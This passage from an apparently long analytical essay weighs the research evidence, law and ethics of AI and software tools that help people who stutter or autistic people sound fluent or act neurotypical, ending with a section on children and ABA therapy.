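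The researchers then paired non-autistic adults with autistic strangers for a five-minute conversation. Partners showed greater social interest in each other when the non-autistic person had watched the 25-minute video. This is the most relevant evidence so far because the non-autistic participants talked with real autistic people, but a five-minute conversation with a stranger is very different from working with someone for a year.

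People's own accounts of their behaviour are not enough to show how supportive they are. In *Participants Over-Estimate How Helpful They Are in a Two-Player Game Scenario*, people played a game with a computer-controlled partner that disclosed a diagnosis of autism, and they overestimated how helpful they had been. Similarly, a manager who feels more supportive after a training course might not act more supportively.

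There is less research on changing attitudes to stuttering. Perez and colleagues describe a study in which a man who stutters told high school students how stuttering had affected his life. Afterwards the students' attitudes were significantly less negative. Such a talk would cost a school less than providing an app for every pupil who stutters.

### Practising on a simulated autistic partner

NeuroBridge and NeuroWise, described earlier, let non-autistic people practise with an AI character instead. A simulation is always available, and a user's mistakes can't hurt it. But the evidence for these tools is weaker than the evidence for the training videos.

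Haroon and colleagues had 12 people each try NeuroBridge in one session of about 90 minutes, which ended with an interview and a survey. All 12 then described autism as a difference that others need to understand. But the researchers had not asked them about this beforehand, so the answers may show what they already thought. Three of the 12 said they already knew a lot about how autistic people communicate. Participants also mostly agreed that social skills training can benefit autistic people (5.33 out of 7 on average), so many still thought that autistic people should do some of the adapting.

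Participants did learn a skill within the simulation. After getting feedback on an ambiguous message, most picked the clearest version when a similar situation came up. Several were surprised that someone could reasonably answer a question such as "Is there a way to speed this up?" with just "yes".

Some participants came away with a worse impression of autistic people. One thought the character's understanding of text was "a bit below average" because it took common metaphors literally. Others wondered whether the AI underestimated autistic people when the character found a thumbs-up confusing, although the three autistic students who advised on the design had said that simple-looking emojis can be confusing in context.

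The researchers also had trouble simulating bluntness. Several participants thought the character's supposedly blunt messages were neutral, and were confused when the system offered them replies such as "What's with the attitude?" All of the defensive reactions mentioned earlier also came from this exercise. One participant felt that the feedback put the character's wishes ahead of their own.

*NeuroWise* has a stronger design because it includes a comparison group. In the simulation, the user comes home with Thai food on a Friday, when their autistic partner, Alex, always has pizza. Alex is upset by the change and the smell of curry. Fifteen people talked to Alex with the program's help, and another 15 had the same conversation without it.

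Before and after, participants rated two statements from 1 to 7, one of which was that most communication problems would go away if autistic people followed typical social rules. Agreement fell by 0.63 points in the group with help and rose by 0.30 in the other. The difference was statistically significant, but it was small and based on only two statements. The group with help also finished the conversation in fewer messages (a median of 8 versus 11), but Alex was about as stressed at the end in both groups.

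The rise in the comparison group suggests that a difficult conversation with a simulated autistic person may make people slightly more inclined to blame autistic people. A company that offers its staff such a chatbot without explanations could therefore make matters worse. But the group had only 15 people, so the rise could be due to chance.

It is unclear whether the group with help changed their attitudes or learned which answer the program favoured. They were asked whether autistic people are to blame just after a conversation in which they read explanations that Alex's distress was understandable. The developers measured the effect only once, at the end of a session of about 20 minutes. Users currently learn what a language model predicts an autistic person would feel, and the developers say that autistic collaborators should help to design and evaluate future versions.

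Both tools would be worth testing again with autistic people as the judges. Researchers could recruit pairs of colleagues, one autistic and one not, and have half of the non-autistic colleagues use the simulator. Three months later, the researchers would ask the autistic colleagues whether they felt better understood and were masking less at work, without telling them who had used the simulator.

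### What the law requires

Laws can reduce the pressure to conform without changing anyone's opinions, by limiting what employers and schools may do. They affect some tools in this field more than others.

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer in the EU may not use software that scores an employee's enthusiasm from their face or tone of voice. It is less clear whether the ban covers a system that scores "confidence", because the Act's list of examples of emotions includes excitement and embarrassment but not confidence. A program that only counts pauses infers no emotion, so the ban doesn't cover it. But the Act classifies AI used in recruitment as high-risk and requires safeguards such as testing and human oversight.

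Smart glasses that label emotions are outside the ban when a family uses them at home. In a classroom they would infer the emotions of teachers and other children, so a school would have to rely on the medical exception. The Act's preamble gives therapeutic use as an example of this exception. A product sold as treatment for autism might qualify, while the same product sold as a general social aid probably would not. The law therefore gives developers a reason to describe autism as a medical problem, a description many autistic critics reject. Chatbot coaches that judge only typed replies and software that makes speech fluent do not infer emotions from a person's face or voice, so the ban does not cover them.

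In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act requires employers with at least 15 employees to make reasonable accommodations for qualified applicants and workers with disabilities, unless this would cause undue hardship. Its definition of disability includes conditions that substantially limit speaking or communicating. Under federal regulations, autism should easily qualify. Pamela Mertz, who started an employment programme at the National Stuttering Association, says the law covers stuttering but employers apply it inconsistently.

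Accommodations can be simple. The National Stuttering Association's *Interviewing Guide For Employers* suggests adding 5 to 15 minutes to an hour-long interview, letting candidates answer complex questions in writing, and asking whether they prefer video, audio or a phone call. In an automated interview, the equivalent might be a longer time limit or a human interviewer. The Act also restricts selection tests that screen out disabled people, unless the employer can show that the test is job-related and necessary for the business. A scorer that marks down stuttering would be hard to defend when hiring a data analyst, and somewhat easier when hiring a newsreader.

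The duty applies only to limitations the employer knows about, so someone who uses a speech corrector or a chatbot to pass as fluent or non-autistic can't expect accommodations for the disability they have hidden. An employee could ask to use such a tool as an accommodation, but an employer can't simply impose one instead of being patient. Under the regulations, disabled workers may refuse an accommodation, although they lose protection if they then can't do the essential parts of the job.

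The general principles of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities include "respect for difference and acceptance of persons with disabilities as part of human diversity". They also include respect for disabled children's right to preserve their identities, which is relevant to any programme that trains young children to behave less autistically. Governments that have joined the convention must work to combat stereotypes. This duty supports training for employers and classmates.

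The convention allows speech therapy and social coaching. It requires governments to provide services that help disabled people become as independent as possible. These services must be voluntary, so its terms allow an adult to choose a fluency app but don't allow a school to make a pupil use one. The convention binds governments, not app developers, so its effect depends on national laws. The EU has joined it, but the United States has signed without ratifying, so an American parent or employee can't rely on it in court.

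## Is it wrong to offer these tools to people who ask for them?

Adults are mostly free by law to use a speech corrector or a social coach, and companies are mostly free to sell one. Selling one could still be wrong, even if it worked perfectly. Suppose Maya, who stutters, wanted to use a speech corrector in a phone interview, and it worked live without delaying her speech or adding words she didn't say. Critics could object that the software treats her speech as defective, that stigma keeps her choice from being free, that the company profits from prejudice, or that her use of it will make life harder for other people who stutter.

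### Does the tool treat a way of speaking as a defect?

One objection concerns what a speech corrector implies about people who stutter:

1. A device that removes a stutter places the whole problem in the speaker.
2. The problem actually arises between the speaker and the listener.
3. People who believe that the problem is all theirs learn to be ashamed of how they speak.
4. It is wrong to offer something that misplaces the problem and teaches shame.

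Therefore it is wrong to offer a speech corrector.

In *The Construction of the Disabled Speaker*, the philosopher Joshua St. Pierre compares stuttering with a heavy accent. Listeners who struggle to follow an accent usually blame the speaker, but if one of them moved to a place where everyone had that accent, they would discover that their own hearing had never been neutral. Similarly, a listener who loses patience with someone who stutters, or finishes their sentence wrongly, causes some of the breakdown in communication.

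St. Pierre accepts that an extra 20 seconds can matter during surgery or when a parent warns a child about traffic, but thinks it seldom matters otherwise. He notes that long-winded people waste as much time and nobody pities them. He concludes that listeners are disturbed mainly by the sight of someone who can't fully control their body. He quotes the writer Marty Jezer, whom an interviewer considered fully qualified to be a copywriter but told to come back after taking care of his speech. On this view, devices that reduce stuttering encourage people to see their own speech organs as shameful and do nothing to change the interviewer's assumptions.

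Ashley Shew, a philosopher of technology who became an amputee after cancer treatment, calls the attitude behind such devices "technoableism". Kinross, in *What needs fixing?*, quotes her definition, a belief in technology that counts eliminating disability as a good thing to strive for. In an extract from her 2023 book (Public Seminar, 2023), Shew contrasts exoskeletons, which help a person climb stairs and so let the building stay as it is, with wheelchairs, which require a ramp. A speech corrector is like the exoskeleton, whereas a voice assistant that waits through a block accommodates the speaker, as a ramp does.

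The best reply is that wanting to change something doesn't imply that it is defective. Maya can want the interview to go smoothly without thinking her stutter is shameful, just as a bilingual applicant can use the interviewer's language without thinking less of her own. St. Pierre's claim that such devices cause shame is empirical, but he supports it with theory and personal accounts, not measurements. He also grants that speech therapy does much good.

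Shew doesn't reject all technology for disabled people either. According to Amplitude, a magazine for amputees, she distinguishes technology that pushes people towards non-disabled standards from technology that lets them live as they choose. The same software could do either, since Maya might turn it on for one call or her employer might make her use it for all of them. Much of the insult therefore comes from the advertising and the terms of use. Samsung's talk of a "missing faculty" presents people who stutter as broken, but a company could sell a similar product without describing them that way.

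The Stammering Collective quotes the writer Richter, who thinks speech pathologists should have to justify their work by "something more than merely auditory aesthetics". It is reasonable to ask the same of software companies. A tool that gets someone through an interview meets that standard, but one that only makes a voice note sound tidier may not.

### Can stuttering or autism be a difference and still be worth changing?

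Some critics go further and say there is nothing to correct. In an article by the University of Alberta (2024), St. Pierre says that he would not change his speech if he could, and that there is "something inherently valuable in it". The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes, who has limited mobility, defends a more modest view. Her "mere-difference view" holds that disability makes a person different but doesn't by itself make their life worse.

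Barnes accepts that disability has bad effects, and that some would remain without prejudice. According to Lim's *Review of Elizabeth Barnes' The Minority Body*, she distinguishes an effect on part of a life from an effect on the whole of it. In *Reply to Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu* (2016), Barnes says she would be at a disadvantage in running in any society. She denies that fewer options must mean lower wellbeing, since nobody assumes that Scrooge's greater money and power give him a better life than Bob Cratchit's. Similarly, Maya might find blocks unpleasant even among patient listeners and still have as good a life as someone fluent.

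This view doesn't make it wrong to offer Maya the corrector, because a person can want to change something neutral, such as where they live. Barnes says there is nothing wrong with looking for ways to remove disability, because some disabled people want this and some probably still would in a fairer world. She objects when people treat such research as the main hope of all disabled people.

In *Disability and mere difference*, Kahane and Savulescu defend the objection that the mere-difference view would make causing disability acceptable. Barnes replies that becoming disabled can seriously harm people even if being disabled doesn't, because the change disrupts their lives and they may not have consented to it. *Is it Bad to Be Disabled?* argues that her defence fails. Lim points out that she doesn't explain how to weigh a disability's good and bad effects against each other, and that her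 theory covers only physical disability. Applying it to autism therefore needs a further argument.

Biopolitical Philosophy's *Elizabeth Barnes's Difference Principle and the Limitations of (Their) Analytic Philosophy* (2021) criticizes Barnes from the opposite direction. It argues that her account can't bring about the change that justice requires because it stays too close to the usual conception of disability as something natural.

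The case for selling Maya the software doesn't depend on whether stuttering makes life worse. If it does, she has an extra reason to want the tool, and if it doesn't, she may still want it. The mere-difference view is an objection to advertising that pities her, but not to selling it to her.

### Is a choice made under stigma a real choice?

Companies often answer criticism by saying that people ask for their products. Critics have an argument against relying on such requests:

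1. People hide a stutter or autistic traits largely because others treat them badly when they don't.
2. A choice made to escape unjust treatment is not free.
3. A request justifies a sale only if the person made it freely.

Therefore a company can't defend its product by saying that people asked for it.

*A Conceptual Analysis of Autistic Masking* (Pearson and Rose, 2021), whose subtitle refers to "the illusion of choice", describes masking as self-protection and not necessarily a conscious decision. People who have absorbed a lifetime of negative messages may not notice that they are masking, and those who learn late in life that they are autistic may struggle to tell which habits are their own. Pearson and Rose draw on the sociologist Erving Goffman, who observed in 1963 that people monitor themselves both to hide a stigmatised trait and to limit further stigma once others know about it.

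Some evidence suggests that stigma drives masking. *The workplace masking experiences of autistic, non-autistic neurodivergent and neurotypical adults* cites a study of 223 autistic adults in which those who saw their autistic identity as more stigmatised also masked more.

Even if stigma explains the request, refusing it doesn't remove the stigma. Without the corrector, Maya would face the same interviewer with one fewer option. Similarly, a locksmith doesn't wrong anyone by selling a stronger lock to someone worried about burglaries, even though the burglaries are wrong and the buyer would rather not need the lock.

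According to Widdows in *The Neglected Harms of Beauty*, the political philosopher Clare Chambers thinks it can be rational for women to have cosmetic surgery, but only because of an unjust context. Chambers concludes that the state has reason to act against the pressure to have it.

Another reply comes from Barnes, who argues that people have often dismissed what marginalised groups say about their own lives, as they did with gay people in the 1950s, and that this has led to serious mistakes and harm. She uses this point to defend disabled people who say their lives are good, but it also applies to those who say they want to change. A critic who dismisses Maya's request as a product of stigma needs better evidence than the existence of stigma.

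Autistic people disagree about whether learning neurotypical behaviour makes them freer. *Toward understanding and enhancing self-determination* reports that its participants used masking to gain more control over their lives but wanted to live in a society where they could stop. The paper contrasts them with autistic men in earlier research, who felt that learning to act in neurotypical ways increased their autonomy. Pearson and Rose also accept that many people may see masking as a workable social strategy.

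The argument against offering these tools is much stronger when the person offering them is also the source of the pressure. An employee whose manager suggests a speech corrector may reasonably fear the consequences of saying no. A stranger selling the same software has no such power over her, unless the advertising plays on her fears.

### Do companies share the blame for the prejudice?

Margaret Little, a bioethicist, developed an argument about cosmetic surgeons that also fits companies selling fluency or social training. Amadio (2010), in *Are Cosmetic Surgeons Complicit in Promoting Suspect Norms of Beauty?*, explains it. Applied to these tools, it goes like this:

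1. A norm is suspect if its content is "steeped in injustice".
2. The expectation that everyone should speak fluently or behave like a non-autistic person is suspect.
3. Anyone who endorses, promotes or unduly benefits from a suspect norm is complicit in it, even if they mean only to relieve suffering.
4. Companies that sell conformity do at least one of these things.

Therefore these companies are complicit.

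Little's clearest example is surgery to make Black people look white. Amadio replies that cultural norms are not always suspect. A man who has his protruding ears pinned back may be responding to social pressure, but that pressure doesn't target a historically stigmatised group.

Some speech and social norms are unjust and others are not. It isn't unjust to expect a pilot to give an urgent warning quickly, or to expect people not to insult their colleagues. Expecting a data analyst never to block in a meeting is harder to defend. Treating an averted gaze as a sign of dishonesty is unjust because it penalises many autistic people who have done nothing wrong.

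Little thinks a good surgeon doesn't promote suspect operations, helps patients explore alternatives, speaks out against the pressure, and occasionally operates when there seems to be no other way to relieve real suffering. A software company following her advice would not advertise fluency as a route to success. It would tell Maya that she could ask for extra time or mention her stutter at the start, and would still sell her the corrector if she wanted it. Samsung's campaign for Impulse didn't meet this standard. Whispp, whose founder talks about self-expression rather than fluency, comes closer.

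Amadio doubts that surgeons will campaign against their own profession and thinks it would be unreasonable to require them to. He suggests they could promote acceptance of varied appearances without turning patients away. Software companies could also promote acceptance while still serving their customers, but a company that loses customers when listeners become more patient has little reason to try very hard.

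He also reports Ravelingien and colleagues' argument that respecting patients' autonomy means holding them jointly responsible, which would make Maya partly responsible for a prejudice that harms her. But Little defines complicity as endorsing, promoting or unduly benefiting from the norm, and Maya does none of these when she uses the corrector to get a fair hearing.

Another reply is that surgeons have special duties as doctors, while an app developer sells an ordinary product. This reply holds for podcast-editing software that removes stutters along with lip smacks, but not for companies that call their apps treatment, because they use medicine's authority to sell them.

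### Can one person's choice make things worse for others?

Maya's decision may also affect people who never use the tool. Widdows writes that "the choices of some gradually reduce the choices of all". She argues that as a beauty practice such as removing body hair or dyeing grey hair becomes more common, people who go without it begin to look abnormal.

In *Ableism and ChatGPT*, a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, the disabled philosopher Mich Ciurria similarly predicts that people who can hide their natural voice with a chatbot may feel obliged to. Ciurria also recognises that ChatGPT could help the millions of people with communication disabilities, and objects to professors punishing students who use it.

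An invented example shows when this kind of pressure can leave everyone worse off. Suppose 100 people who stutter can each use a speech corrector or be heard to stutter. Using the tool costs 4 points, for the money, the bother and the feeling of speaking in someone else's voice. Being heard to stutter costs only 2 when nobody uses the tool. As the tool spreads, listeners become less used to stuttering and less patient with it, so the cost rises. If *p* is the share of people using the tool:

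Cost of being heard to stutter = 2 + 6*p*

The costs are equal when 2 + 6*p* = 4, which gives *p* = 1/3.

| Share using the tool | Cost of being heard to stutter | Cost of using the tool | Average cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| One-third | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Half | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Two-thirds | 6 | 4 | 4.67 |
| Everyone | 8 | 4 | 4 |

People gain by using the tool only when more than one-third of the group uses it. If an advertising campaign or a few large employers push use past that point, it will tend to spread until all 100 people use the tool. Each person then bears a burden of 4, twice as much as when nobody used it. Anyone who gave up the tool alone would bear a burden of 8, but they would all be better off if they stopped together.

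The example also shows that individual consent doesn't answer the objection, because one person's choice to use the tool harms others who didn't agree to it. When 50 people use the tool, the next person to switch is better off by about 1 point. But the switch leaves each of the 49 people who still stutter openly worse off by 0.06 points, which adds up to about 3 points.

Now suppose that being heard to stutter does 6 points of harm, however many people use the tool. Each user is then 2 points better off, and those who don't use it are no worse off than before, so the objection no longer applies.

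A mixture of the two is also possible. If the burden of going without the tool started at 6 and rose to 8 as the tool spread, people who used it would have a burden of 4 and still be better off than before. People who couldn't or wouldn't use it would be worse off. They might include people with severe stutters, because software recognises their speech worst, and people like St. Pierre who value how they speak.

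The argument therefore depends on whether using these tools raises the penalty, which none of the studies of speech correctors or social coaches described earlier measured. The evidence of discrimination at work suggests that the penalty is already high, but not that these tools would raise it. Widdows admits that rising beauty standards could make people with visible differences stand out more, or could lead others to stop expecting them to meet the standard at all.

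St. Pierre notes that nobody tells a deaf person to "listen up", but people tell those who stutter to "spit it out" because they believe that enough effort would fix the problem. Advertising for a corrector could strengthen this belief, and so raise the penalty, even if few people bought one. Researchers could test this by telling half of a group of volunteers that free software now removes stutters, then asking everyone to rate the same applicant who stutters.

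The pressure is probably greater in writing than in speech. Stuttering is rare enough that most listeners may not notice if they hear less of it. But people of all kinds use chatbots to polish their emails. If most employees in an office do this, an autistic colleague's blunt message will stand out more, whether or not other autistic people use chatbots.

Even if the penalty rises, that doesn't mean companies should refuse Maya. Her effect on other people would be tiny, while the interview matters a great deal to her. Widdows recommends treating the harm from beauty practices as a public health problem, with measures such as education and limits on advertising, rather than blaming or banning the people who use them. For speech correctors, that might mean banning claims that fluency is necessary for success while leaving the software on sale.

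### Relief for people who cannot wait

The argument for offering these tools to adults is simpler:

1. Adults are entitled to decide how they present themselves, unless this does serious harm to others.
2. Some adults want to sound fluent or learn neurotypical habits.
3. Other people's attitudes won't change soon enough to help them.
4. Refusing them the tool would not make those attitudes change faster.

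Therefore it is permissible to offer it.

Critics can best respond by challenging the last premise. *Teaching higher education staff to understand and support autistic students* notes that masking, even when it protects people, doesn't address the unwelcoming environment that causes it. Similarly, an interviewer who never hears a stutter has no chance to learn patience with it. That is a loss, but it would be unfair to make Maya risk a job to educate him. People who want to teach others by stuttering openly can choose to do so.

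The conflict between giving people relief and changing how others treat them is sharper when one organisation pays for both. An employer that buys speech correctors may decide that it no longer needs to train interviewers or allow extra time. Some applicants won't want the corrector, which is a reason to insist on those adjustments as well.

A general ban is also hard to defend because people's needs vary. One autistic adult may need a device to speak at all, another may want to rehearse for a court hearing, and a third may be exhausted by years of small talk and want to stop. Someone who is proud of their stutter may still want help saying an address quickly when calling an ambulance. St. Pierre's own examples of urgent situations support this.

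Not all disability scholars accept crip theory's call to claim disability as an identity and defy ideas of what is normal. The British sociologist Tom Shakespeare, who has restricted growth, has argued that both bodies and society limit people, and that many people with impairments don't want disability to define them. St. Pierre acknowledges that many people who stutter resist the word "disabled", but *Wednesday Words*, from International Stuttering Awareness Day, calls stuttering "undeniably a form of disability". A person can accept that description without wanting to make a political point every time they answer the phone.

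Given this disagreement, neither activists nor companies can claim to know what people who stutter or autistic people want as a group, though critics may still be right about the tools' effects.

### Why children are different

The case for selling Maya the corrector relies heavily on her being an adult who asked for it. A four-year-old who wears emotion-reading glasses or practises with a robot usually hasn't asked for anything. Critics can therefore make a stronger argument about children:

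1. Young children can't give informed consent, so their parents decide for them.
2. Parents should decide according to the child's interests, not other people's comfort.
3. Training a child to look non-autistic mainly serves other people's comfort.

Therefore it is wrong to give a child such training.

Much of this argument comes from the debate about ABA, the reward-based therapy on which some of the robot programmes draw. *For Whose Benefit?* (Autistic Self Advocacy Network, 2021) says that ABA aims to make autistic children look and act non-autistic, and that autistic people rarely help design such services. The therapy's early history adds to the distrust. *The Neurodiversity Critique of Applied Behavior Analysis Therapy for Autistic Children* (Leone, 2025) describes a 1965 *Life* magazine article that presented shouting at a boy and slapping him as part of an extraordinary new treatment.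 Leone also discusses whether ABA should be reformed or abolished.

Wilkenfeld and McCarthy's *Ethical Concerns with Applied Behavior Analysis for Autism Spectrum "Disorder"* (2020) argues that a dominant form of ABA systematically violates basic principles of medical ethics, and that its supposed benefits don't make up for this. According to the parenting website Fatherly, Wilkenfeld began researching ABA after his own child's diagnosis. His main concern is autonomy. He thinks parents should make the decisions that best respect a child's freedom, and that ABA relies on coercion. He also argues that teaching children to camouflage their autism harms their mental health. The evidence for that harm is still mostly correlational, so the objection about coercion is stronger.

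Parents can reply that they shape children without consent all the time, by teaching manners, insisting on reading and paying for braces. Fritz (2022) uses a similar idea against Barnes in *Removing Disability in Children*. Barnes, as Lim explains, supports principles against interfering with traits central to a person's identity, such as whether they are gay or straight. Fritz argues that non-interference is the wrong standard for children because parents have to protect a child's interests, and concludes that parents may therefore remove a child's disability at least sometimes.

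Fritz is right that leaving a child alone isn't always best, but under her standard parents still have to show that the training serves the child. One useful question is whether a skill would be worth having if nobody minded how the child behaved. Learning to say "stop" or "I need help", with speech or a device, helps a child whoever else is there. Making eye contact is useful mainly when others insist on it. It might still protect a child from bullies, but the school should deal with the bullies first.

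The objection is weaker for a child who stutters and is frustrated at not getting a word out. But parents should still ask what the child finds difficult before they choose a fluency app, especially since many young children stop stuttering anyway.

Children who are too young to consent can still refuse. According to slides published by the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, behavioural therapists seldom seek consent or a child's own agreement, known as assent. A therapist could ask a child before each session, let the child take off the glasses or leave the robot, and treat repeated refusal as a reason to change the goal. Older children should have more say. A 15-year-old who finds a chatbot coach herself and wants to practise for a summer job is in much the same position as Maya.

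The younger the child, the stronger the evidence of benefit should be, because the training may be harder to undo. Someone who uses a speech corrector for one event can delete it afterward, but a child who learns to hide autistic traits at four may not remember any other way to behave, and may struggle as an adult to decide whether to stop.
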